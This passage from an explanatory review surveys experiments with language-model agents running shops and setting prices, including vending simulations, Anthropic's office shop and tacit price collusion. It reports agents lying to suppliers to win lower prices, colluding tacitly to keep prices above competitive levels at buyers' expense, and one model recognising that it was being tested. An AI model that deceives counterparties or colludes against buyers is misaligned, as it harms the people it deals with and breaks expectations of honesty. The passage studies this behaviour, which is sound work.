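| Small price | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Big price | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Average bill | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Seller's income | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Buyer's income | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

With no rule, the posted prices explain only a small part of the loss. In the first column, the incomes imply that sellers gave the big treatment to about 56% of buyers. If they had billed honestly, the average bill would have been about 4.1, and they would have lost only about 0.1 a round. But the average bill was 3.4. The sellers apparently provided the big treatment in many cases and charged for the small one, which is the reverse of overcharging. That would account for about 0.7 of the 0.8 they lost. (The estimate is rough because the published prices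 are averages over sellers, not over sales.)

Verifiability, a rule designed to protect buyers, prevents sellers from undercharging in this way. Sellers under this rule also posted a big price of about 6, enough to cover its cost, and made a small profit.

Erlei and Meub point out that a seller can't keep making such losses unless somebody compensates it. A public clinic might want an agent like this and cover its losses out of taxes. An ordinary shop owner who wrote "total payoff" into a prompt, hoping for satisfied customers, would have to bear the losses.

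Sellers prompted to be fair did not need to sell at a loss, since an equal split would have given each side about 3 per visit. But in the repeated market with no rule and no reputation, these sellers earned about zero, while buyers earned 5.6 a round. Sellers with customers charged about 5 for the big treatment, which cost them 6. In a typical round, one seller had nearly all the buyers, so the others had to cut their prices to get any. Competition seems to have pulled the sellers away from the objective in their prompt.

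### Sellers that undercut each other

Karten and colleagues studied this kind of competition in a simulation called The Crash. Five sellers offer the same good for 365 days. Each starts with $500 in cash and buys stock at $1 a unit. About 30 buyers arrive each day, and each compares a few randomly chosen sellers and buys from the cheapest. A seller sees some of its rivals' prices from the day before and its own results for the last three days, then sets a price and orders stock. Each day it pays $2 in overhead and a 5% tax on its cash. A seller whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

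Karten and colleagues ran each version three times with five sellers, so each result covers 15 sellers. When buyers compared three sellers at a time, 87% of the Gemini 3 Flash sellers and 67% of the GPT-5.4 sellers went bankrupt, but none of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers did. The Gemini sellers undercut one another until their prices were below the unit cost of $1. After most had failed, the survivors charged much more. Final prices averaged $3.42 with Gemini and $3.69 with GPT-5.4, compared with $1.94 in the Claude markets, where all five sellers were still trading.

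Only two of the 15 Gemini sellers survived, so at least one of the three markets must have ended with no sellers at all.

### Bankruptcy at a price above unit cost

A seller that prices above unit cost can still go bankrupt, because it also has to pay overhead. The table shows how long $500 lasts under the simulation's profit formula if sales are steady, each buyer takes one unit and the seller orders only what it sells.

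| What the seller does | Daily profit before tax | Day the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Sells 18 units a day at $0.90 | −$3.80 | 40 |
| Sells at exactly $1, or sells nothing | −$2.00 | 51 |
| Sells 6 units a day at $1.20 | −$0.80 | 68 |
| Sells 6 units a day at $1.94 | $3.64 | Never (cash settles near $73) |

If the five sellers share the buyers equally, each makes six sales a day and must charge at least $1.33 to cover its overhead. The key cutters in the first section had no overhead, so they could survive by charging only what a unit cost them. Here, sellers who cut their prices to unit cost, as the Bertrand argument predicts, will go bankrupt even if they calculate that cost correctly.

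In theory, sellers should compete harder when each buyer compares more of them, which should lower prices and cause more sellers to fail. If each buyer looks at only one of the five sellers, a price cut can't win buyers from a rival. If each looks at three, the cheapest seller gets 60% of the buyers, the next gets 30%, the third gets 10% and the other two get none. If each looks at all five, the cheapest seller gets every buyer.

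Karten and colleagues told some sellers never to sell below unit cost plus overhead, not to follow rivals' price cuts, and to order stock cautiously. This price-holding prompt also included the best days from each seller's own past. When three of the five sellers had the prompt and each buyer saw only one seller, the bankruptcy rate fell to between 13% and 20%. When each buyer saw three sellers, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT-5.4 sellers still failed, and Gemini's rate fell to 7% only when all five sellers had the prompt. When buyers saw all five sellers, more than 65% failed with every model, even if every seller had the prompt. The absence of Claude bankruptcies when buyers saw three sellers is therefore little evidence of how Claude would do when buyers see more.

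The prompt's failure in the most transparent market needn't mean that the sellers ignored it. Suppose all five obey, and they hold their prices at $1.50, $1.60, $1.70, $1.80 and $1.90. The first seller gets all of the buyers. The other four sell nothing and are bankrupt by day 51, although nobody has sold anything below cost. To survive, the sellers would have to choose the same price, and the prompt doesn't tell them which one. (Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to avoid price wars, which a later section covers.)

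It's also debatable whether the bankruptcies are bad. Karten and colleagues count them as market failure, but five sellers is a lot for 30 buyers a day, since one seller could serve them all and cover its costs at a price of $1.07. Buyers in this market suffer mainly after the price war, when a sole surviving seller can charge more than three times its unit cost.

### Whether the low prices were predatory

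Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising the price to recover the losses. From the outside, the Gemini markets look like a successful example. No new sellers can enter, and a lone survivor charging $3.42 would make about $70 a day if all 30 buyers kept buying, which is a lot compared with the $500 each seller starts with.

But the strategy works badly here, because the sellers start with equal cash. As the table shows, a seller that charges $0.90 and attracts 60% of the buyers runs out of money on day 40, while a rival that orders no stock lasts until day 51. The predator can win only if its rivals also cut their prices or have wasted money on stock they can't sell. Gemini's rivals did cut their prices, so a seller might have gambled on that, but the gamble would have failed in any market where no seller survived.

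Leftover stock is a more ordinary explanation for some of the low prices. A seller can't undo what it has already spent on stock, so if it has more than it can hope to sell, or needs cash to get through the week, selling for $0.80 is better than not selling. In that case, its mistake was the earlier order. The agents may also have reacted to the rival prices they saw each day, without any plan. They could see the unit cost, so ignorance of it can't explain why they sold at a loss.

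The agents wrote out their reasoning before every decision, which could help show whether they sold at a loss to drive out rivals. An agent with that plan should mention outlasting its rivals or raising the price later. Karten and colleagues describe the high prices as a result of the collapse and present no evidence that any seller had planned for them.

### A shop that gave in to its customers

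A seller can also lose money when it has no rivals to undercut. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

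Claudius lost money running its shop. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without researching what they cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. Buying a large batch of metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

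Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item has to be marked up by at least a third of its cost to avoid a loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer told it that the neighboring staff fridge had the same drink for free. It raised a price because of high demand only once in the first phase, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit.

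Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. This explains the discounts well. It is less convincing for the cubes, because Claudius hadn't checked its costs, and it doesn't explain the soft drink, since the helpful answer would also have been profitable.

Helpfulness also cannot mean a general concern for the buyer's payoff, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 both cheated buyers of expert services when their prompts stated no objective. Those buyers could only accept or refuse an offer, whereas the office customers could plead, argue and try again the next day. Perhaps the models tend to grant what people ask for and give less weight to how those people fare otherwise. An experimenter could test this by letting buyers of expert services message the seller before it sets its prices.

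### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by the end of the second phase, the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks and had opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had made many other changes.

Some of the changes dealt directly with selling below cost. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a customer's request, which usually led to higher quotes. Anthropic considers these compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

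Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and banned margins below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so the manager had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

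The improvement has too many possible causes for anyone to say how much was due to better models. Besides the new tools and instructions, the customers had grown tired of pressing for deals. And when people did try to trick the shop, it remained vulnerable. One employee proposed a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, and both agents were keen to sign it. Under the proposed terms, the shop would have paid the difference if the price of 400 pounds of onions rose and received it if the price fell. It would have charged no fee for taking on that risk. (A colleague then told the agents that US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and they cancelled the deal.)

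Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### Newer models in a simulated shop

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, so many models can be compared under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original version, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the agents lost money without any error in pricing, because they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered.

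Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The objective is explicit in the prompt: "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance".

The table gives average balances at the end of the year for selected models. Most of the figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026).

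| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

All but one of these models finished with at least ten times their starting money. The exception, Grok 4.3, started with $500 and ended with $35, but it could have sold everything above cost. The location fee alone is $730 a year, so if Grok 4.3 traded for the full year, it must have taken in at least $265 more than it spent on stock. Like many sellers in The Crash, it may have made too little profit on its sales to cover its overhead.

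According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times the best model's balance. Part of the difference between models comes from what they pay for stock. Andon Labs found that the best performers get low prices by bargaining persistently or looking for other suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also recognised that it was being tested and suspected that suppliers and complaining customers were part of a trap, but Andon Labs believes this caution explains only part of its low score, 新智元 reports.

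In this setting, recent models show little of the leniency that ruined the office shop. Claude Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Both also lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had evidently made the number up.

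Newer models may still be generous under the conditions of the office shop. The simulated customers don't spend months looking for ways to trick the agent, as Anthropic's employees did, and the prompt tells the agent that only its bank balance counts. A fair test would put the newest models in the office shop with the original tools and equally persistent customers.

### Losses without customers

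Andon Labs has since tested the newest models with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up and ran 15 online businesses, all of which lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five. Every business had $1,000 of starting capital and 77 hours to make a profit, and the agents couldn't approach potential customers unasked.

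Ten of the businesses never sold anything, so low prices can't explain most of these losses. The agents spent money on things like advertising and attracted almost no buyers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first despite losing an average of $89 per business and selling nothing. It had spent only about $65 per business on advertising. Three days is a short time to find a new company's first customers, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to start a business than of how these models set prices.

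## Price competition between sellers that cannot communicate

In many experiments, language model sellers that can't exchange messages keep prices well above the level that theory predicts for a single round of competition. Most of these experiments use the same simulated market, so this section starts with that market's numbers.

### The standard test market

Several sellers offer similar products. Buyers' tastes differ, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals loses some buyers but not all of them. Seller i's share of the buyers follows the logit formula:

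qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [Σⱼ e^((a − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the seller's price, a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the value of buying nothing, and μ measures how much tastes differ. When μ is small, the products seem nearly identical to buyers, so a price cut attracts many buyers. The seller's profit is πᵢ = (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the unit cost.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses four sellers and sets a = 2, a₀ = 0, c = 1 and μ = 0.25. Each offer then has a pull of e^(4(2 − p)), buying nothing has a pull of 1, and an offer's share of buyers is its pull divided by the total. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each has a pull of about 0.82, gets 0.82 ÷ (4 × 0.82 + 1), or 19% of the buyers, and earns 1.05 × 0.19 = 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its pull rises to 7.39, and it gets 68% of the buyers and earns 0.34.

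| | All charge 1.33 | All charge 2.05 | One charges 1.50, three charge 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers | 25% each | 19% each | 68% for the cutter, 7% for each rival |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 2% | 24% | 9% |
| Profit | 0.08 each | 0.20 each | 0.34 for the cutter, 0.08 for each rival |

The equilibrium price is 1.33 when the game is played once, and the joint monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers earn the most as a group at the monopoly price, but each can earn more by charging less while the others stay there.

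The collusion index places a market's average profit π̄ between the equilibrium profit πᴺ and the joint monopoly profit πᴹ:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The index is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 at joint monopoly. A high index doesn't prove that the sellers have an understanding, and a low one doesn't prove that they compete. For example, if all four charge 3.00, 93% of buyers buy nothing, each seller earns 0.03, and the index is −0.4.

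### Why a high price can still be an equilibrium

The prediction of 1.33 applies to sellers that compete only once, but Lee told the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. As with the cafés, a high price can then be an equilibrium.

Under the cafés' rule, each seller charges 2.05 until somebody charges less, and 1.33 from then on. The most profitable cut is to about 1.61, which earns 0.36 once and 0.08 in every later round. If the chance of another round is δ, keeping to 2.05 pays when

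δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.082), which is about 0.56.

With two sellers, the same calculation gives 0.39. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a general version for two sellers. They show that both sellers must be patient enough, and that a higher target price requires more patience.

Agents that hold a price of 2.05 depart from the one-period prediction but not from all economic theory. If rivals would not retaliate, however, a seller that stays at 2.05 gives up profit. It may not have enough information to detect this, because experimenters usually hide the demand formula.

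### GPT-4 and the fear of price wars

Much of this research builds on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026). Earlier experiments had found high prices with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running score for each. Unlike a language model, which can start at once, Q-learning needs a long and costly training period before it prices well, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use it to set prices.

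Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in the logit market for 300 periods. Each seller saw its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights for itself to read in the next period. Nothing in the prompt suggested cooperating with the rival or retaliating against it. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the best price when it had no competitor.

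They compared two prompts, here called the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both gave long-run profit top priority. The profit prompt repeated that goal, while the undercutting prompt encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With two sellers, the equilibrium price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is 1.92. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the equilibrium. The undercutting prompt produced an average price of 1.69. The profit prompt produced higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits close to the joint monopoly level.

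The extra sentence seems to have changed what the agents focused on. It can't have taught them anything new, because agents with the profit prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price sells more. Wording also mattered in auctions, where agents reminded that low bids mean low payments kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win.

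When one seller had the profit prompt and its rival had the undercutting prompt, the rival charged less and earned more. A merchant might therefore regret using the profit prompt, even though both sellers earn the most when both use it.

Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, they rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.04. They also erased the agent's insights in both cases, but that alone can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence prices, though 0.04 is small compared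 with the 0.45 gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices.

Instructing agents to prefer early profit to later profit left the average price at 1.69, although this preference should make them compete harder. These agents wrote about price wars more often than agents with the original undercutting prompt did.

The agents expected rivals to retaliate against price cuts, but the actual retaliation was mild. With the profit prompt, a seller whose rival cut its price by 10 cents lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and eventually by about 2 cents if the rival's cut lasted. If that were the whole response, a patient seller would gain by cutting until both charged about 1.56, far below the prices these agents maintained. The estimate is an average over ordinary price changes, and a sudden deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Forcing one seller to make such a cut and observing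 the other would show whether it does.

GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved similarly when Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt on it in February 2026 with reasoning effort set to high. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits imply a collusion index of 0.43.

### When the sellers run on different models

Competing firms will often buy pricing tools that run on different models. Lee tested this with the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four used minimum reasoning and a shortened version of the profit prompt. Lee tested 11 market compositions, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table covers the last 50 periods. A run counts as near monopoly if its index is at least 0.6, and as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

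| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
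| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

The GPT markets have the lowest index and the highest average price. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3, where most buyers buy nothing. The agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last. In four of the Gemini runs, the sellers also did badly because they stayed at their opening price of 3.00. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each was earning less than half of what it would have earned under ordinary competition.

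These failures make it hard to believe that careful calculation explains the successful markets. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods, then mostly held them at whatever level they had reached. Claude's opening price is the midpoint of the range the prompt allowed, 0 to 5, so a different range might lead to different prices. Lee could check this by changing the upper limit.

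Retaliation was also rare once prices had settled. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its own price in the next period 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Most of the high prices seem to have lasted because few sellers tried to undercut them.

DeepSeek sellers exploited Gemini's higher prices. When the two competed, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini charged 1.85. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini when the two met, although they tied in 14 of 20 runs. Of the three models that could keep prices high, Gemini raised them most and gained least. This result is familiar in the economics of price leadership, where a firm that keeps its price high loses sales to followers that price just below it. Lee warns that a court looking for the firm that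 led prices up would find the one that profited least.

Lee reports that in the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned the most, with 0.16, ahead of DeepSeek with 0.12 and Gemini with 0.09. The average profit in that market was close to the equilibrium level, so the sellers had little extra profit to divide.

Mixing models in a market did not reliably lower prices. Pairing Gemini with another model usually raised the index above the average for the two models' single-model markets, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT lowered it below that average. None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that markets with one seller running each model are more competitive than the average single-model market, and buyers in them got nearly the full benefit of equilibrium prices.

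Lee expects the ranking of companies to change as providers replace their models. Results already differ between OpenAI's models. GPT-5 nano's prices drifted, while GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort held prices between the equilibrium and monopoly levels in the two-seller market.

### When the goods are identical

High prices are harder to explain when the goods are identical, because the seller with the lowest price gets every buyer. If sellers again retaliate permanently against any price cut, two sellers can share the monopoly profit only if the chance of another round is at least one half, and four sellers can do so only if it is at least three quarters.

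Bichler and colleagues tested the two types of agent described in the first section. The price-list agent saw all recent prices and named one price each period, while the summary agent saw only a summary of its own results and gave probabilities. When two price-list agents met, buyers kept only 15% of the gains from trade, so prices were about 85% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. When two summary agents met, prices moved towards cost and buyers kept 95%.

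To see which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues started with the price-list agent in the logit market and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. The information the agent saw affected prices more than the form of its answer. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between prices and the equilibrium level, and doing both lowered prices further. With all the features of the summary agent, prices were 13% of the way from equilibrium to monopoly.

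The agents' notes fit this result. Agents that saw raw histories and rival prices nearly always wrote about the rival, for example about avoiding a price war. Agents that saw summaries and no rival prices wrote about which of their own prices had led to sales. An agent that knows only that it failed to sell at a high price will try a lower one, and if its rival does the same, both end up pricing near cost.

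Aiming for long-run profit isn't enough to keep prices high. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that maximises total profit over time, moved towards competitive prices against five of seven opponents, counting a copy of itself. The price-list agents did not use such an algorithm but still kept prices high.

### One seller holds the price and another undercuts it

When Bichler and colleagues put different types of agent in the same market, one often kept its price high while another took most of the sales, a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest.

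In one run, a price-list agent faced an agent that saw summaries and was also allowed to see its rival's prices. After about 45 periods, the price-list agent stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. The other agent matched that price in two thirds of the periods, when they split the buyers, and charged one step less in the remaining third, when it got them all, so it earned two thirds of the profit. The price-list agent could have tried to win those buyers back, but a price war would have left both with almost nothing, while staying at the ceiling gave it a third of a large profit.

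When the experimenters hid prices from the rival, the rival could no longer undercut by exactly one step. It learned from its own sales that high prices were working and raised its price after the price-list agent did. The price-list agent occasionally cut its price below the rival's to win buyers back, then returned to the ceiling. Prices moved in cycles around a lower average of 0.26, but the rival still took 71% of the profit.

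Neither type of agent always earns more. In a market run on another model, GPT-5.6 Terra with medium reasoning, the price-list agent took 96% of the profit when competing with a summary agent that named a single price. In a market with three price-list agents, the agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices again. In a market with four, they settled at the price ceiling and shared the profit equally. Each of these mixed or larger markets was run only once, so these results show what can happen but not how often.

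A simple opponent can also help push prices up. One program in the study raised its price by a step whenever it made a sale and lowered it by a step when it didn't. The price-list agent matched the program's price from the third period onward. Both then sold something every period, so the program kept raising its price and the agent kept following until they reached the ceiling in period 21.

Bichler and colleagues do not claim that any of these patterns is an equilibrium. To show that, they would have to replace one agent's strategy with others, let its rivals respond as usual, and find that none of the replacements earned noticeably more. An agent that holds its price at the ceiling while its rival keeps taking the buyers might well earn noticeably more with a different strategy.

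### What makes high prices fail

Keppo and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to value each period's profit at 95% of the previous period's. Short-sighted agents valued only the current period's profit. Each market ran ten times, and each run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at the latest.

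They compare every price with 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers, but the equilibrium price falls as more sellers join the market. The last column of the table uses the correct benchmarks for each number of sellers, where 0% is the equilibrium price and 100% is the joint monopoly price.

| Sellers | Average price | Position between equilibrium and monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 73% |
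| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 32% |
| Two patient, only one sees rival prices | 1.58 | 23% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 24% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 67% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 100% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 42% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 26% |

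The two-seller results fit the theory of repeated games well. Patient sellers kept prices high, short-sighted sellers priced almost exactly at the one-period equilibrium, and a mixed pair fell in between. Hiding the rival's prices from one seller should weaken that seller's retaliation. If a seller detects only half of its rival's price cuts, the patience its rival needs to keep charging the two-seller monopoly price rises from 0.39 to about 0.56, and if it detects none, no amount of patience is enough.

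A smaller model didn't disrupt the market. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price steady, the smaller one gradually followed it, and the larger one then charged slightly less than the smaller one.

The results for larger markets are harder to reconcile with theory. Three sellers settled on 2.00, which is exactly the joint monopoly price for three but also a convenient round number. Five sellers never settled. Keppo and colleagues report that their prices were only 3% above the competitive level, but the gap is about 15% when measured against the correct equilibrium of 1.31. For markets that never settled, the reported price is the lowest on offer in the final period, so the average price was higher still. In theory, five sellers this patient can also sustain the monopoly price, since they need a value of only about 0.62. They seem to have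 had trouble agreeing on a price without talking.

Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. When one seller was short-sighted, the average fell to 2.00. Keppo and colleagues interpret this drop as weaker collusion. But charging more than the monopoly price reduces the sellers' own profits. At those average prices, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the patient pair and 0.97 for the mixed pair, which means the mixed pair came much closer to acting like a monopolist.

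Telling two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price to 1.04, barely above cost. A seller that simply competed would charge 1.47 and earn about ten times as much. The instruction protected buyers, but a firm would have little reason to use it, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether the firm had done so.

A single seller that refuses to collude can lower prices even in theory. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to make and sell for at most 1. Suppose there are ten sellers, who all charge 1 and threaten to charge 0.10 if anybody cuts their price. Each earns 0.10 a round by sharing the market. A seller that triggers the threat can earn at most about 0.10 a round afterwards, so cutting gains it almost nothing, and the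 price of 1 is very nearly an equilibrium.

Now one seller, perhaps a person setting prices by hand, switches to a simple rule that over time earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. It soon undercuts the others, which triggers the threat, and the price falls to about 0.10. Other threats would let the price stay higher after such a switch, but Collina and colleagues prove that if the seller that switches was earning no more than the median, the average price in a long game with N sellers can be at most about (1 + ln N)/N. This limit is 0.33 for ten sellers but 0.85 for two, so it offers buyers little protection when there are only two. The limit no longer holds if the other sellers can recognise which seller has switched and adapt to it.

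In a two-seller example from Bichler and colleagues, a learning program that used its rival's observed prices priced a step or two below the price-list agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the price-list agent gave up its high price. Field evidence on older pricing software also suggests that one adopter isn't enough to raise margins. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins in two-station markets rose after both stations had adopted the software, but not after only one had.

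### When sellers choose quantities

In Cournot competition, sellers decide how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Suppose two bakers can make loaves for $2 each, and the price of a loaf is $14 minus $1 for every loaf the two bring to market. In equilibrium, each brings 4 loaves, the price is $6, and each earns $16. If each brought only 3, the price would be $8 and each would earn $18. But a baker who brings 3 while the other brings 4 earns only $15, so cutting back from 4 to 3 raises a baker's profit above $16 only if the other does it too.

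In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) ran a more complicated version in which firms also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs. The agents didn't know the rules of the market and had to learn from their results. Language models produced competitive amounts when they played against firms that always produced the equilibrium quantity or always gave the best response to recent results. When they played against each other, they held output down and prices rose. Deshpande and Jacobson describe the highest price both as 200% of the equilibrium price and as 200% above it, so it was either double or triple that price.

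They argue that the models understood the market, because the models did well against the fixed opponents and chose nearly the best investment. The results against the fixed opponents are good evidence. The investment choices are weaker evidence, because the best investment was also the largest the rules allowed, so an agent could find it by always investing the maximum.

In markets with firms of different sizes, the large and medium firms cut their output, while the small ones produced about the equilibrium amount or more. So the models weren't following a general rule to produce little. Requiring only the few largest firms to play their best response brought prices back to equilibrium, and the remaining language models adjusted without being told to.

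Sellers of several goods can also avoid competition by dividing the market. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could each produce two goods, and each had lower costs for one of them. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the good that the other made more cheaply. Some of this specialisation is efficient because it lowers production costs, but it leaves buyers of each good with a single seller.

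*Institutional AI* (2026) used the same market to compare ways of preventing collusion. According to Lee, a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but a system of outside enforcement did. The experiment included GPT-5 Mini, which had dropped its prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it to avoid collusion. An instruction that works when agents set prices may therefore fail when they choose what to produce.

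## Price agreements between sellers that can communicate

Sellers that can exchange messages can promise each other to keep prices up. According to economic theory, they have very little reason to keep such a promise unless they expect to keep competing with each other.

### What a promise is worth

Suppose the two café owners talk before opening and promise each other to charge $5. No court will enforce the promise, because US law bans price-fixing. If the cafés compete for only one hour, the promise shouldn't affect their prices, because each café earns more by charging $4, whatever the other charges. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender.

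If another hour is likely enough, the cafés can keep charging $5 without speaking, but talking helps them reach that price. If both charge $4 and one raises its price to $5 alone, its profit falls from $8 to $6 an hour until the other follows. If they talk first, both can raise their prices in the same hour.

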